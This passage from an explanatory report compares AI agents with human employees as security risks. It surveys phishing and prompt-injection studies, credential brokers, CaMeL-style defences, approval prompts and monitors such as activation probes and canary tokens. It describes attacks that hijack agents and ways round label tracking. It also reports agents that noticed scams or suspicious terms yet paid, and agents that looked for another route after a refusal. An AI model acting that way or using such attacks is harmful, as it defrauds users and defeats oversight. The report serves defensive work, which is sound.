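*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared 22 people with six agents and found that both often fell for the same deceptive designs, but for different reasons. People skimmed the page or clicked out of habit. Agents sometimes noticed the trick but carried on because dealing with it wasn't part of the task. When a shop added an extra item to the cart, 70% of people avoided paying for it. An agent running on Claude 3.7 noticed the extra item and went to the checkout anyway.

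Newer agents do the same on sites that are plainly criminal. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites reported by victims and authorities, and gave six recent models ordinary tasks on them. The agents paid, handed over credentials or took some other harmful final step on 11% to 35% of the sites, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the worst rate, yet it recognised 98% of the sites as scams when the researchers asked it. Some agents remarked on suspicious terms and then treated the user's request as permission to accept them.

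This seems to me the most worrying difference between agents and employees, because a person who realizes a shop is fraudulent will rarely enter the company's card number.

Wu and colleagues didn't test people on the same sites, so their study can't show how many would have recognized the deception. Adding a one-sentence warning to the agents' instructions made the agents harder to deceive but less likely to finish tasks on sites that weren't deceptive.

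### Why the phishing rates can't simply be compared

None of these studies gave people and agents the same phishing emails, and San Diego's click rate of one in eight measures something different from an agent's failure rate. The hospital counted employees as failing as soon as they clicked, though some would surely have stopped at a page asking for a password. Wu and colleagues counted an agent as failing only if it completed the harmful step. The hospital also counted employees who never opened the email as safe, whereas an agent that sorts a mailbox reads every email.

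How often an agent falls for phishing also depends on how much effort the attacker makes. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six email agents phishing messages from public collections, and the agents caught all of them. When the researchers used another model to improve the emails by trial and error against each agent, four of the six missed many of them, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up well. The San Diego emails were not refined in this way against individual staff members.

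The agent's instructions can matter even more. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) asked 11 models to judge emails written to fool people, under ten different sets of standing instructions. One older model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1% of the phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. For comparison, Litvak cites rates of 9% to 20% for people in simulations. A firm's agent could therefore be much harder or much easier to fool than its staff, depending on a few sentences in its instructions.

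People and agents may both be more easily fooled by phishing emails that look routine than by ones that look urgent. Tan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to miss emails that seemed to continue work already under way, and better at spotting ones that relied on authority or urgency. The link was weak and came from only 180 tests, but San Diego's staff also mostly ignored warnings about their passwords and clicked on dull notices about vacation and the dress code.

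### An employee and an agent compared

An insider can be weak in ways other than being easy to fool. The table compares a typical employee with a typical business agent, though both vary widely.

| | Employee | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually what one job needs, often with some excess | Often what several jobs need |
| Speed | Minutes or hours per task | Seconds or minutes |
| Working hours | Mostly the working day | Any time |
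| Asking a colleague | Easy and normal | Only if its training or software makes it stop |
| Fear of consequences | Dismissal or prosecution | None that a firm can rely on |
| Logs | Incomplete, but investigators can question the person | Can cover every step, but are long |
| Removing access | Close the person's accounts | Quick, if the firm knows which credentials the agent holds |

Suppose an attacker emails the 40-person firm false bank details for a supplier at two in the morning. An employee would see the email at nine and might ask colleagues whether they had heard about the change. An agent that runs overnight could pay by five past two, giving the attacker nearly seven hours to move the money before an employee saw the email.

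Some agents do stop and ask the user. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent handed control back to the user in several of the 16 tasks, for example before accepting terms of service. The other four agents never did so as a precaution. An agent that asks too often saves its user little time, so developers have a reason to make it ask rarely.

A mistake by an agent does more harm when the agent has broader access. According to SpyCloud, criminals who sell access to companies charge about $700 for an ordinary account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. An attacker who compromises an agent with administrator rights gets the more expensive kind of access without having to find the administrator.

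Agents also have advantages. Nobody can bribe an agent with money, and it has no grudge against its manager. It doesn't get tired, and it can check the sender's full address on every email if instructed to. A caller posing as the help desk can't trick an agent that has no phone access. SpyCloud reports from Verizon's data that 41% of breaches involving social engineering (tricking people) used channels other than email, and that people click more often on phishing that reaches them by phone.

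Software can record every tool call an agent makes, which should be another advantage, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively in practice. Investigators can also ask a deceived employee what happened, and the answer will usually be more reliable than an agent's.

### When every copy fails together

A message that fools one employee may fail on the next, as the San Diego figures suggest. Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, so they tend to fail together.

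If each person at the 40-person firm has an independent 10% chance of falling for an email, the attacker can expect to fool four of them, and the chance that all 40 resist is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If 40 agents also have a 10% chance each but always respond the same way, the expected number fooled is still four, but there is a 90% chance that none is fooled and a 10% chance that all 40 are.

An attacker who needs only one way in and has just one email to send should therefore prefer to target the staff. Correlation helps an attacker who wants to compromise many accounts at once, or who has rehearsed on a copy of the agent, which is impossible with a human employee.

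Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tended to fail against the same attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the fake-simulation template beat nine models, and a single participant wrote all 63 successful attacks that used it. More reassuringly, none of Tan and colleagues' six sets of tailored emails worked well on every agent, and success depended more on the agent than on the set of emails.

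A firm can have a second agent check the first, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that this check can fail if both agents use the same model, because the same input may fool them both. Using a different developer's model for the second agent may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer to test questions, and that more accurate models agree on their errors more often. The study used ordinary questions, so the finding may not carry over to attacks.

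Shared weaknesses are also faster to repair. When a developer fixes one, every customer who uses the new version gets the fix, whereas the San Diego employer had to train its staff individually, as each person clicked a phishing link.

### New insiders, or old accounts?

People who agree that agents are risky disagree about what kind of risk they pose. Palo Alto Networks treats agents as a new kind of insider that attackers will find easier to turn against an organization than a person. Cuvin and colleagues' results support the claim that agents are easier to deceive, but Guo and colleagues' results don't. Cuvin and colleagues also warn that people who delegate to agents may face more privacy leaks and unwanted spending than people who browse for themselves. The case that agents are weaker than human insiders is stronger on access and speed, where their disadvantages don't depend on which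 test one trusts.

Others see agents as a new case of a familiar problem, badly managed service accounts. Sophos groups agents with other machine identities, and its security chief, Ross McKerchar, says agents are gaining privileges "faster than security teams can track them". Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) reports that only 34% of organisations regularly replaced or audited the credentials of service accounts and other machine identities. On this view, a firm needs an inventory of its agents, narrower permissions and keys that expire, as it does for other service accounts.

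The report is based on a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries by the research firm Vanson Bourne, according to Expert Insights' *Identity Breaches Hit 71% of Organizations in Past Year* (2026). Seven in ten said their organisation had suffered an identity-related breach in the past year. According to Security Management, the magazine of ASIS International, they cited human error slightly more often than weak management of machine identities, and 26.7% blamed an employee who had deliberately helped the attacker.

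These answers can't establish whether agents or people are weaker. The category for machine identities covers much more than agents, and security leaders may find it easier to blame a colleague's error than a system they approved. Organisations with weak management of machine identities were 28% more likely to report financial theft, but they may have been careless about much else. Sophos also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells products for these problems.

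The service-account view fits most of the known attacks, in which thieves stole keys and didn't need to deceive a model. It doesn't account for hijacking, though. A backup job with far too much access is dangerous if somebody steals its key, but an attacker can't get it to send the backups elsewhere by emailing it instructions, as they might with an agent.

Guo and colleagues raise the possibility that capable agents could become better than people at avoiding manipulation, and so make excellent delegates. Tan and colleagues' results give this some support, since Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email in all six of their tailored sets, including the set designed to beat it. Dziemian and colleagues also found that more capable models within the Claude family resisted attacks better. But Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned for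 longer.

One explanation is that developers train their models hard against prompt injection and focus less on deceptive shops. If so, agents will first become safer than employees against the attacks that developers test for, and a firm can't assume that the improvement extends to other attacks. Employees are unlikely to improve much, given how little San Diego's training achieved, whereas an AI company can make every copy of its agent safer or more vulnerable with a single release.

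## Can an agent work without holding its own keys?

An agent can use a service without holding the key that authorizes its requests. In the invoice attack, the software around the model attached the payment key to the order, so the model never received the key. A firm can also have a separate program attach keys, one that the agent can't inspect. It can replace permanent keys with tokens that expire quickly, work from only one machine or permit very little. These measures make theft harder or less rewarding, but most of them do little against hijacking.

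### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a program that holds an agent's keys and adds them to the agent's requests. An ordinary vault releases a key to the program that asks for it, so the agent ends up with a copy. A broker keeps the key and makes the call itself. If the 40-person firm had one, its agent would check whether the contractor's code had arrived like this:

1. The agent's software gives the model a list of named connections, such as "code repository" and "payments", but no keys.
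2. The model picks the repository connection and asks for the latest changes.
3. The software passes the request to the broker, which runs in a separate container, under another user account or on another machine.
4. The broker checks that the request is going to the web address an administrator approved for that connection.
5. The broker adds the repository token and sends the request.
6. The repository's answer comes back through the broker to the agent.

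An agent that doesn't hold the token can't send it to an attacker, even if planted text tells it to. If the agent tries to use the repository connection with the attacker's address, the request goes out without the token or is blocked.

All of this depends on the separation in step 3. A broker running under the agent's own user account would protect little, because other programs under that account could probably read the broker's keys.

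The healthcare design in *Caging the Agents* puts the broker in a "sidecar", a container that runs next to the agent's. The sidecar holds the keys for GitHub, Google's cloud and the agent's own AI model. It also limits the number and size of requests and where they can go. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests to the sidecar but can't copy the keys.

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a stricter broker in *CapSeal*. It accepts only requests in a prescribed form, under a permission that the agent can't pass to anyone else, and it carries out remote logins itself. They have built a prototype but only planned the tests against prompt injection, so the paper doesn't yet show that the design works.

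The broker also has to verify which agent is calling. If the agent proves its identity with a password, that password is another secret for attackers to steal. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an alternative called SPIFFE, a standard in which the system running a program gives it a short-lived identity document. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secret store, now accepts these documents directly.

Storing every key in one place creates an attractive target, as the attacks on AI gateways show. In June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their keys. Still, a small program that holds the keys and never interprets strangers' emails is easier to defend than an agent that does.

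### Corvic's test of its own vault

Patrick Kenney and four colleagues at the company Corvic AI tested one such broker, their employer's own product, in September 2026. Their paper, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divides the exposure of a key into five stages:

1. **Introduction:** somebody puts a reusable key into a chat, a source file or an agent's configuration.
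2. **Propagation:** conversation histories, logs, memory stores and generated code accumulate copies.
3. **Trigger:** planted text, a malicious tool or an ordinary model error leads the agent to reveal or misuse the key.
4. **Execution:** the key's permissions allow somebody to read, change or delete data, or to run up a bill.
5. **Persistence:** the key goes on working outside the agent.

A broker can eliminate the first two stages if no key ever enters anything the agent can read. Kenney and colleagues state that a broker alone doesn't deal with the last two. An agent with no key can still ask the broker for an action that is permitted but destructive.

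The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September in the sandbox, the closed-off environment where Corvic's platform runs agents' code. The first used a connection to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second used one to GitHub. In both, test code looked for the key and tried to make the vault send it to the wrong place. The researchers wrote down the result they expected from each probe beforehand.

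GitHub accepted a request and returned the account's identity, although the test code had supplied no credential and found no key in the request before sending it. The vault must have added the key later. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. The researchers also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and no key came back. OpenAI's API rejected their requests because they had no key, so the vault had not sent it another service's key. The cloud metadata services, from which Zenity's researchers took credentials in the AgentCorruption attack, didn't answer within six seconds.

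All 16 probes passed, but the connection to FRED didn't work. FRED requires its key in the web address, and the vault was set to put it elsewhere in the request, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, but the agent would have had no data. The paper counts GitHub's working connection among the 16 passes but scores FRED's failure separately. The failure also makes the first experiment less informative, because a search for leaks is stronger evidence when the vault is shown to be using the key, and only the GitHub experiment showed that.

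Kenney and colleagues chose the probes themselves and did not test a hijacked agent, browser tools, or an approved service that an attacker controls. They also left out redirects, in which an approved site sends the caller to another address. A poorly designed broker might follow the redirect and send the key there. They accurately describe the study as a functional evaluation and "not a certification".

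The paper also scores eight threats before and after adding a vault. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact, both rated from one to five, and all the scores are the researchers' judgements.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Key pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Key found where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
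| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

Excess permissions and indirect injection have the highest remaining scores in Kenney and colleagues' assessment. These scores make sense because a token that can delete a repository can still delete it when a broker holds the token, and an injection targets the agent's choice of action, which the vault doesn't influence. Kenney and colleagues also write that these two improve least, but by their own scores, misconfiguration improves less than injection does.

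### What a thief can do with a restricted token

An attacker may still copy a credential from the broker, a log or the service that receives it, and how useful the copy is depends on the credential.

If a token lasts 15 minutes, a thief who copies it at a random moment has seven and a half minutes left on average. The attackers in the Dragos study waited hours before trying some keys, and by then such a token would have expired. It would also be useless to a criminal who sells keys weeks after stealing them. But the thief who emptied hrbrmstr's decoy servers used the keys within ten seconds, and 15 minutes is plenty of time for an automated attacker to copy a database or create a new account.

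Short-lived OAuth tokens also usually come with a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who steals the refresh token can often do the same, so it should be stored in the broker, not in the agent's files.

Binding the token to one client also works against thieves who act quickly. *AI Identity* describes a method in which the client holds a private key and signs every request, including its address, the time and a single-use code. The service rejects any request without a fresh signature. However, if the private key is in a file beside the token, the thief will take both. Ganesan would keep the key in hardware that signs requests but never releases it, much as a passkey does for a person logging in. Credentials bound this way would have stopped Zenity's researchers from continuing the AgentCorruption attack on their own machine, but the researchers could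 still have given the agent orders through the chat.

A token can also be restricted to an audience, the one service that should accept it. This stops a malicious or compromised service from using the tokens it receives to access other services.

A credential's scope limits what any holder can do, whether a thief or a hijacked agent. A token that worked only on the public repository would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack. Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing, so that a job that only summarises bug reports cannot change code. This helps less when one task needs both, as with the 40-person firm's agent, which has to read strangers' invoices and pay them.

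| Measure | Theft it stops or limits | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Copying keys from the agent's context, files or memory | Misuse through the broker, or a break-in at the broker |
| Short lifetime | Resale and delayed use | Use within minutes |
| Binding to a client | Use of a copied token on another machine | Use through the original machine |
| Named audience | Use of a token at a different service | Use at the intended service |
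| Narrow scope, or separate read and write identities | Actions outside the token's permissions | Harmful actions within them |

### Why a hijacked agent can keep renewing its access

The Cloud Security Alliance describes a broker that issues a new token for each task. When the coordinating software starts an agent, it tells the broker what access the task needs. The broker checks that the request doesn't exceed the maximum access the application may grant, then issues a token limited to that task and tied to that copy of the agent.

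Short-lived tokens are a clear improvement on a permanent key, but a hijacked agent can still obtain them. A thief who has copied one 15-minute token can use it for at most 15 minutes. If the firm takes three days to notice an attack, someone who controls a continuously running agent can have it obtain 3 × 24 × 4 = 288 genuine tokens. Cutting the lifetime to five minutes would only raise the number to 864.

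Issuing a token for each task helps if the agent has no reason to renew it. An agent that spends ten minutes summarising bug reports gets no payment token, however persuasive the text an attacker has planted in them. But something has to decide which tokens each task needs, and if that is a model that has already read the attacker's text, the attacker may influence the decision. Per-task tokens also protect less when the task needs a payment token, as when the office manager asks the agent to deal with the unpaid bills.

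The broker does give the firm one place to end the attack, because an administrator can block the agent there. Revoking the current token achieves little when the agent can request another.

### Recording both the user and the agent

Many agents use a person's own token, so the service logs the agent's actions as that person's. With proper delegation, the token identifies both the person who gave permission and the agent acting for them, such as an office manager and her invoice agent. The service can then allow only actions that both are permitted to take, and the firm can cut off the agent without locking the manager out.

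This partly solves Hardy's confused-deputy problem, since a junior employee can't use a shared agent to open the payroll file. It doesn't help with the hidden paragraph in the invoice. The manager started that task and is allowed to pay suppliers, so the record would correctly show her as the authorising person but wouldn't show that a stranger chose the account number.

Delegation gets harder when agents call other agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 review, found only two papers on identity and delegation. One extends OAuth with credentials for agents and turns permissions written in plain language into access rules that people can audit. The other proves, within its formal model, that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. WorkOS, which sells login and access software, tells developers who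 depend on long chains to "expect to pioneer".

### Standards in late 2026

Most of the techniques are older than today's agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, argues that firms are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing credentials and leaving permanent keys in files, and should build on standards they already have. It recommends tokens that have narrow permissions, are bound to a client and are limited to one audience. For finer permissions, it points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets an application request permission to pay a particular amount to a particular payee, if the service supports it. An ordinary OAuth scope may cover all payments.

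NIST (2026) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finalised guidance on protecting tokens on 15 September. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the main rules: tokens should last no more than an hour, services should reject any that lack an audience (the service a token is meant for), and nobody should write tokens to logs. The guidance is voluntary. It covers the signed tokens that agents use, but leaves the wider risks of giving agents access for later documents to address.

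Two earlier break-ins explain much of the guidance. In 2020, attackers forged proofs of identity to get past multifactor authentication at thousands of organisations. In the other case, foreign attackers forged tokens with a signing key that had been exposed by mistake, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Short token lifetimes don't stop an attacker who can make new tokens at will, so the guidance also covers how issuers should store and replace their signing keys.

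NIST's work specifically on agents is less advanced. Its February concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk scheduled for 10 November. The outline still describes the project to demonstrate working systems as "planned".

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) explain how to apply existing standards to agents without inventing a new protocol. They work for companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. By September, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption commits the group to developing the text but doesn't make it a standard.

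*AI Identity* reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls for a strict form of OAuth for servers that agents reach over the web. It forbids applications from collecting a user's password and requires a safeguard against intercepted login codes. These rules protect the way an agent gets its token, but they don't limit what the token can do or bind it to the client. MCP servers on the user's own computer usually take their keys from environment variables instead.

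### Adoption and cost

Few developers seem to have built agents that work without holding their own keys. Static keys remain far more common than OAuth among open-source MCP servers. Kim and colleagues find that agent software still has no standard practice for handling secrets. Large institutions haven't made much more progress. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa says the American government has no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies.

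Kenney and colleagues don't report how much delay their vault adds or what it costs to run, but some drawbacks of using a broker are easy to foresee. Somebody has to set up each connection and check that it works, as the FRED failure shows. If the broker stops, the agent can't do anything that goes through it. A firm also can't bind a token or shorten its lifetime unless the service supports it. Where a service offers only permanent keys, the broker has to store one.

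Adoption is most likely slow because, as NIST explains in its post, a permanent key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing credentials until the secure method is also easy. Browser agents are a particularly awkward case because they borrow the user's own session. Standards bodies have begun work on credentials for such agents, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

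### The 40-person firm with a broker

The firm would first revoke the keys in its old configuration file, not just delete the file, because NIST warns that agents may find and use abandoned credentials on their own.

Next, the firm gives the broker four narrower credentials. The email token can read only the suppliers' mailbox. The repository token can read one project, and writing code requires a separate identity that the invoice agent can't use. The cloud role gives access only to the contracts folder, and its credentials expire after an hour. We'll assume the payment service offers only a permanent key, so the broker stores it and sends it only to that service's address.

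A thief who copies every file on the agent's server now gets no payment key. An intruder who stays on the server can still send requests through the broker, but can't keep that access after leaving the server. If a hijacker gets the agent to attack the firm's code, the agent can only read one project.

The hidden paragraph in the invoice still works. When the agent orders a payment to the attacker's account, the broker confirms that the web address is the payment service's, adds the key and sends the order. The broker has no list of suppliers' bank accounts to check the order against.

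## What limits the damage once an agent has been deceived?

Allowing payments only to a list of suppliers' bank accounts would have stopped the payment to the attacker, even though the hidden paragraph had deceived the agent. Defences of this kind limit what the agent can do after a deception succeeds, on the assumption that some will.

### Why filters are not enough

Filters work earlier, by scanning what the agent reads for text that looks like an instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences with a program that kept rewriting its attacks based only on whether earlier versions had worked. Several filters that had blocked nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through a substantial share of the adaptive ones. Two of these filters also removed so much harmless text that they cut agents' success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. Three defences that restrict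 the agent's actions held up better, with attack success rates of 11% or less.

Vague requests made attacks easier. On GPT-4o-mini, an older model, with no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the agent had to get its tasks from the content it read, for example because the user asked it to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates for two more specific kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%. When a request is vague, the attacker's text can pass for ordinary data, which filters aren't designed to remove. If the office manager asks the agent to deal with the unpaid bills, the agent has to take the amount and the account number from the invoices, so an attacker could redirect a payment with a false account number and no added instruction.

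### A fixed program that checks every action

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a "policy engine", an ordinary program outside the model that intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The program doesn't interpret emails, so an email can't deceive it. In the paper's example, it blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user about those between $100 and $500. It can also take earlier steps into account, for instance by holding back an outgoing email if the agent has just read something from a suspicious source.

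For the 40-person firm, the program would check five things before each payment:

1. **Destination:** the request is going to the payment service's address.
2. **Action:** it is a payment, not a change to the list of payees.
3. **User:** the person who started the task may pay bills.
4. **Payee:** the account number is on a list that the agent can't edit.
5. **Amount:** the sum is within the limit and matches an approved order.

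The broker made only the first of these checks. The fourth stops the attack.

Fixed rules work poorly when the same action can be right in one case and wrong in another. Díaz and colleagues point out that an agent that sends an email after reading a document may be delivering the summary the user wanted or helping an attacker steal the document. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The seller and the price may be permitted, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked for. The rules therefore have to cover the task as well as the payment, perhaps by letting the agent pay only invoices that somebody has already approved.

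OpenAI also recommends putting each check close to the system it protects, as with a spending limit that the bank enforces.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and uses tools and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, fixes a weakness in that design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the weakness with a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address is in meeting notes. Text that an attacker plants in the notes can't instruct the planning model, but it can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

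If the 40-person firm used CaMeL, a request to pay the bills would go like this:

1. The planning model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts the details and sends the payments.
2. A special interpreter runs the program, and the text of the emails never reaches the planning model.
3. When the program needs a detail from an invoice, it asks the reading model, which can only return a value such as an amount.
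4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted email is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the firm's policies. One policy might allow payments only to account numbers from a trusted source.

The hidden paragraph can't add a step to the program. It can still make the reading model return the attacker's account number, but that number is labeled as coming from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment or requires the manager's approval. It would do the same with an account number emailed by an honest new supplier. Payments to known suppliers go through if the program takes their account numbers from the firm's own list.

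### What CaMeL cost in usefulness

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and travel booking while reading planted text. *SecureClaw* (2026) later reported that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59, though a small share of attacks on it succeeded.

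Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and traced most of the drop in completed tasks to its policies. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as with them off. Many of the tasks required something the policies forbade.

In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so separating the models was generally enough without the policies. The labels mattered in the other 47.

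With a 2024 version of GPT-4o, the median task also took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as it did without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to long programs, repeated attempts to fix errors in them, and extra calls to the reading model.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which tracks labels in a small programming language. They proved the language's security properties with a computer proof checker. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Randori completes more tasks partly because its plan can declare certain untrusted data acceptable before the agent reads any of it.

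Both successful attacks exploited that permission. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Labels show where a bill came from, but not whether it is legitimate. Garby and colleagues report similar cases in four independent systems. Since the firm's whole task is paying bills that arrive by email, it can't rely on labels alone.

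Labels can also miss information that leaks through a program's choices. Suppose a program sends a harmless message only if an account balance is above $10,000. The message doesn't contain the balance, but a recipient who knows the rule learns that it is above $10,000. CaMeL blocks this simple version, but Garby and colleagues found a variant that gets through. They also showed that an attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time through repeated attempts, because CaMeL's label tracking doesn't cover its retry loop. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that refusals can leak information too. An attacker who can see the full text of a blocked request may learn private data from it, whereas seeing only which tool the system refused is harmless.

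Several agents working together create another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on each of three agents and asked the group to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database containing a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker as well as the colleague. The researchers' fix passes instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. Few attacks on the benchmark succeeded through this gap, but an attacker who knows about it can target it.

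Other successors are designed to waste less work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a plan would break a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, the planning model receives an example of the violation and plans again. The method can reject safe plans. *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted alternative when it blocks an action.

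Agents that work through a screen remain harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an agent clicked an advert that imitated a cookie notice. Extra checks raised token use to more than six times that of an undefended agent, and some attacks still worked.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a firm can apply without new software. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

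- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an agent with all three properties may not work without supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened the third property to include making changes, so the rule covers false payments as well as stolen data.

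Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages somebody's email. An attacker could tell it to forward the inbox. The developer could limit the assistant's exposure to untrusted input by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer could also prevent it from sending data out unchecked by letting it write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

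The 40-person firm's agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' invoices, has access to contracts and money, and makes payments. Under the rule, it may not pay bills overnight unless a reliable check approves each payment. Meta admits that the rule is a poor fit for such background work. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

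### When to ask a person

Each of these approaches relies on a person to decide when a rule can't. Díaz and colleagues would require a person to confirm critical or irreversible actions, such as large deletions, significant payments and changes to security settings. People become careless when they are asked to confirm everything else as well.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate could be sensible, since most of the prompts probably concern safe commands. A trial that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence that people approve dangerous commands. The vendor Hyrax reports that the testers stopped a dangerous command only 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked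 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it sells the agent that can now run for longer without interruption. It may therefore have a commercial reason to make human approval look bad, although Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) says it is the last company that would. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through, and the 89% it caught has to be weighed against how often it blocks safe ones.

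*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) gives a similar impression, based on 409,000 decisions in an independent game where players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. About 34% of the commands were threats and the players knew it was a test, so people at work, who rarely see a threat, may do worse.

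Approval prompts are often poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether the user can undo an action. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a single refusal may not stop them.

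Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users approve nearly all the agent's individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Many of those who rejected a plan may have just disliked it, but they did read it. The 40-person firm could ask the manager only when an account number is new or has changed, and show her the old and new numbers side by side. She should then call the supplier on a number the firm already has, not one from the invoice.

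### Catching a secret on its way out

If prevention fails, a monitor may still detect the agent giving away a secret. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on credential theft.

The first is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. It checks for signs that the model is about to use a secret, before the model writes anything. This helps when the attacker asks for the secret in encoded form, which can hide it from a scanner that reads only the output. On the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 7B, the probe raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts. Its AUROC was 0.998, meaning it would score a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. The probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

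The second monitor plants canary tokens among the text the model can see and scans its output for them. If the context contains m real credentials and k canaries, and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of an alarm is

k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the scanner misses a leaked canary. Chauhan and Revankar measured β at about 1%. With one real key and nine canaries, the chance of an alarm is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. It drops sharply if something in the context reveals which key is real. Their prototype keeps the real keys out of the model's view, so m is zero.

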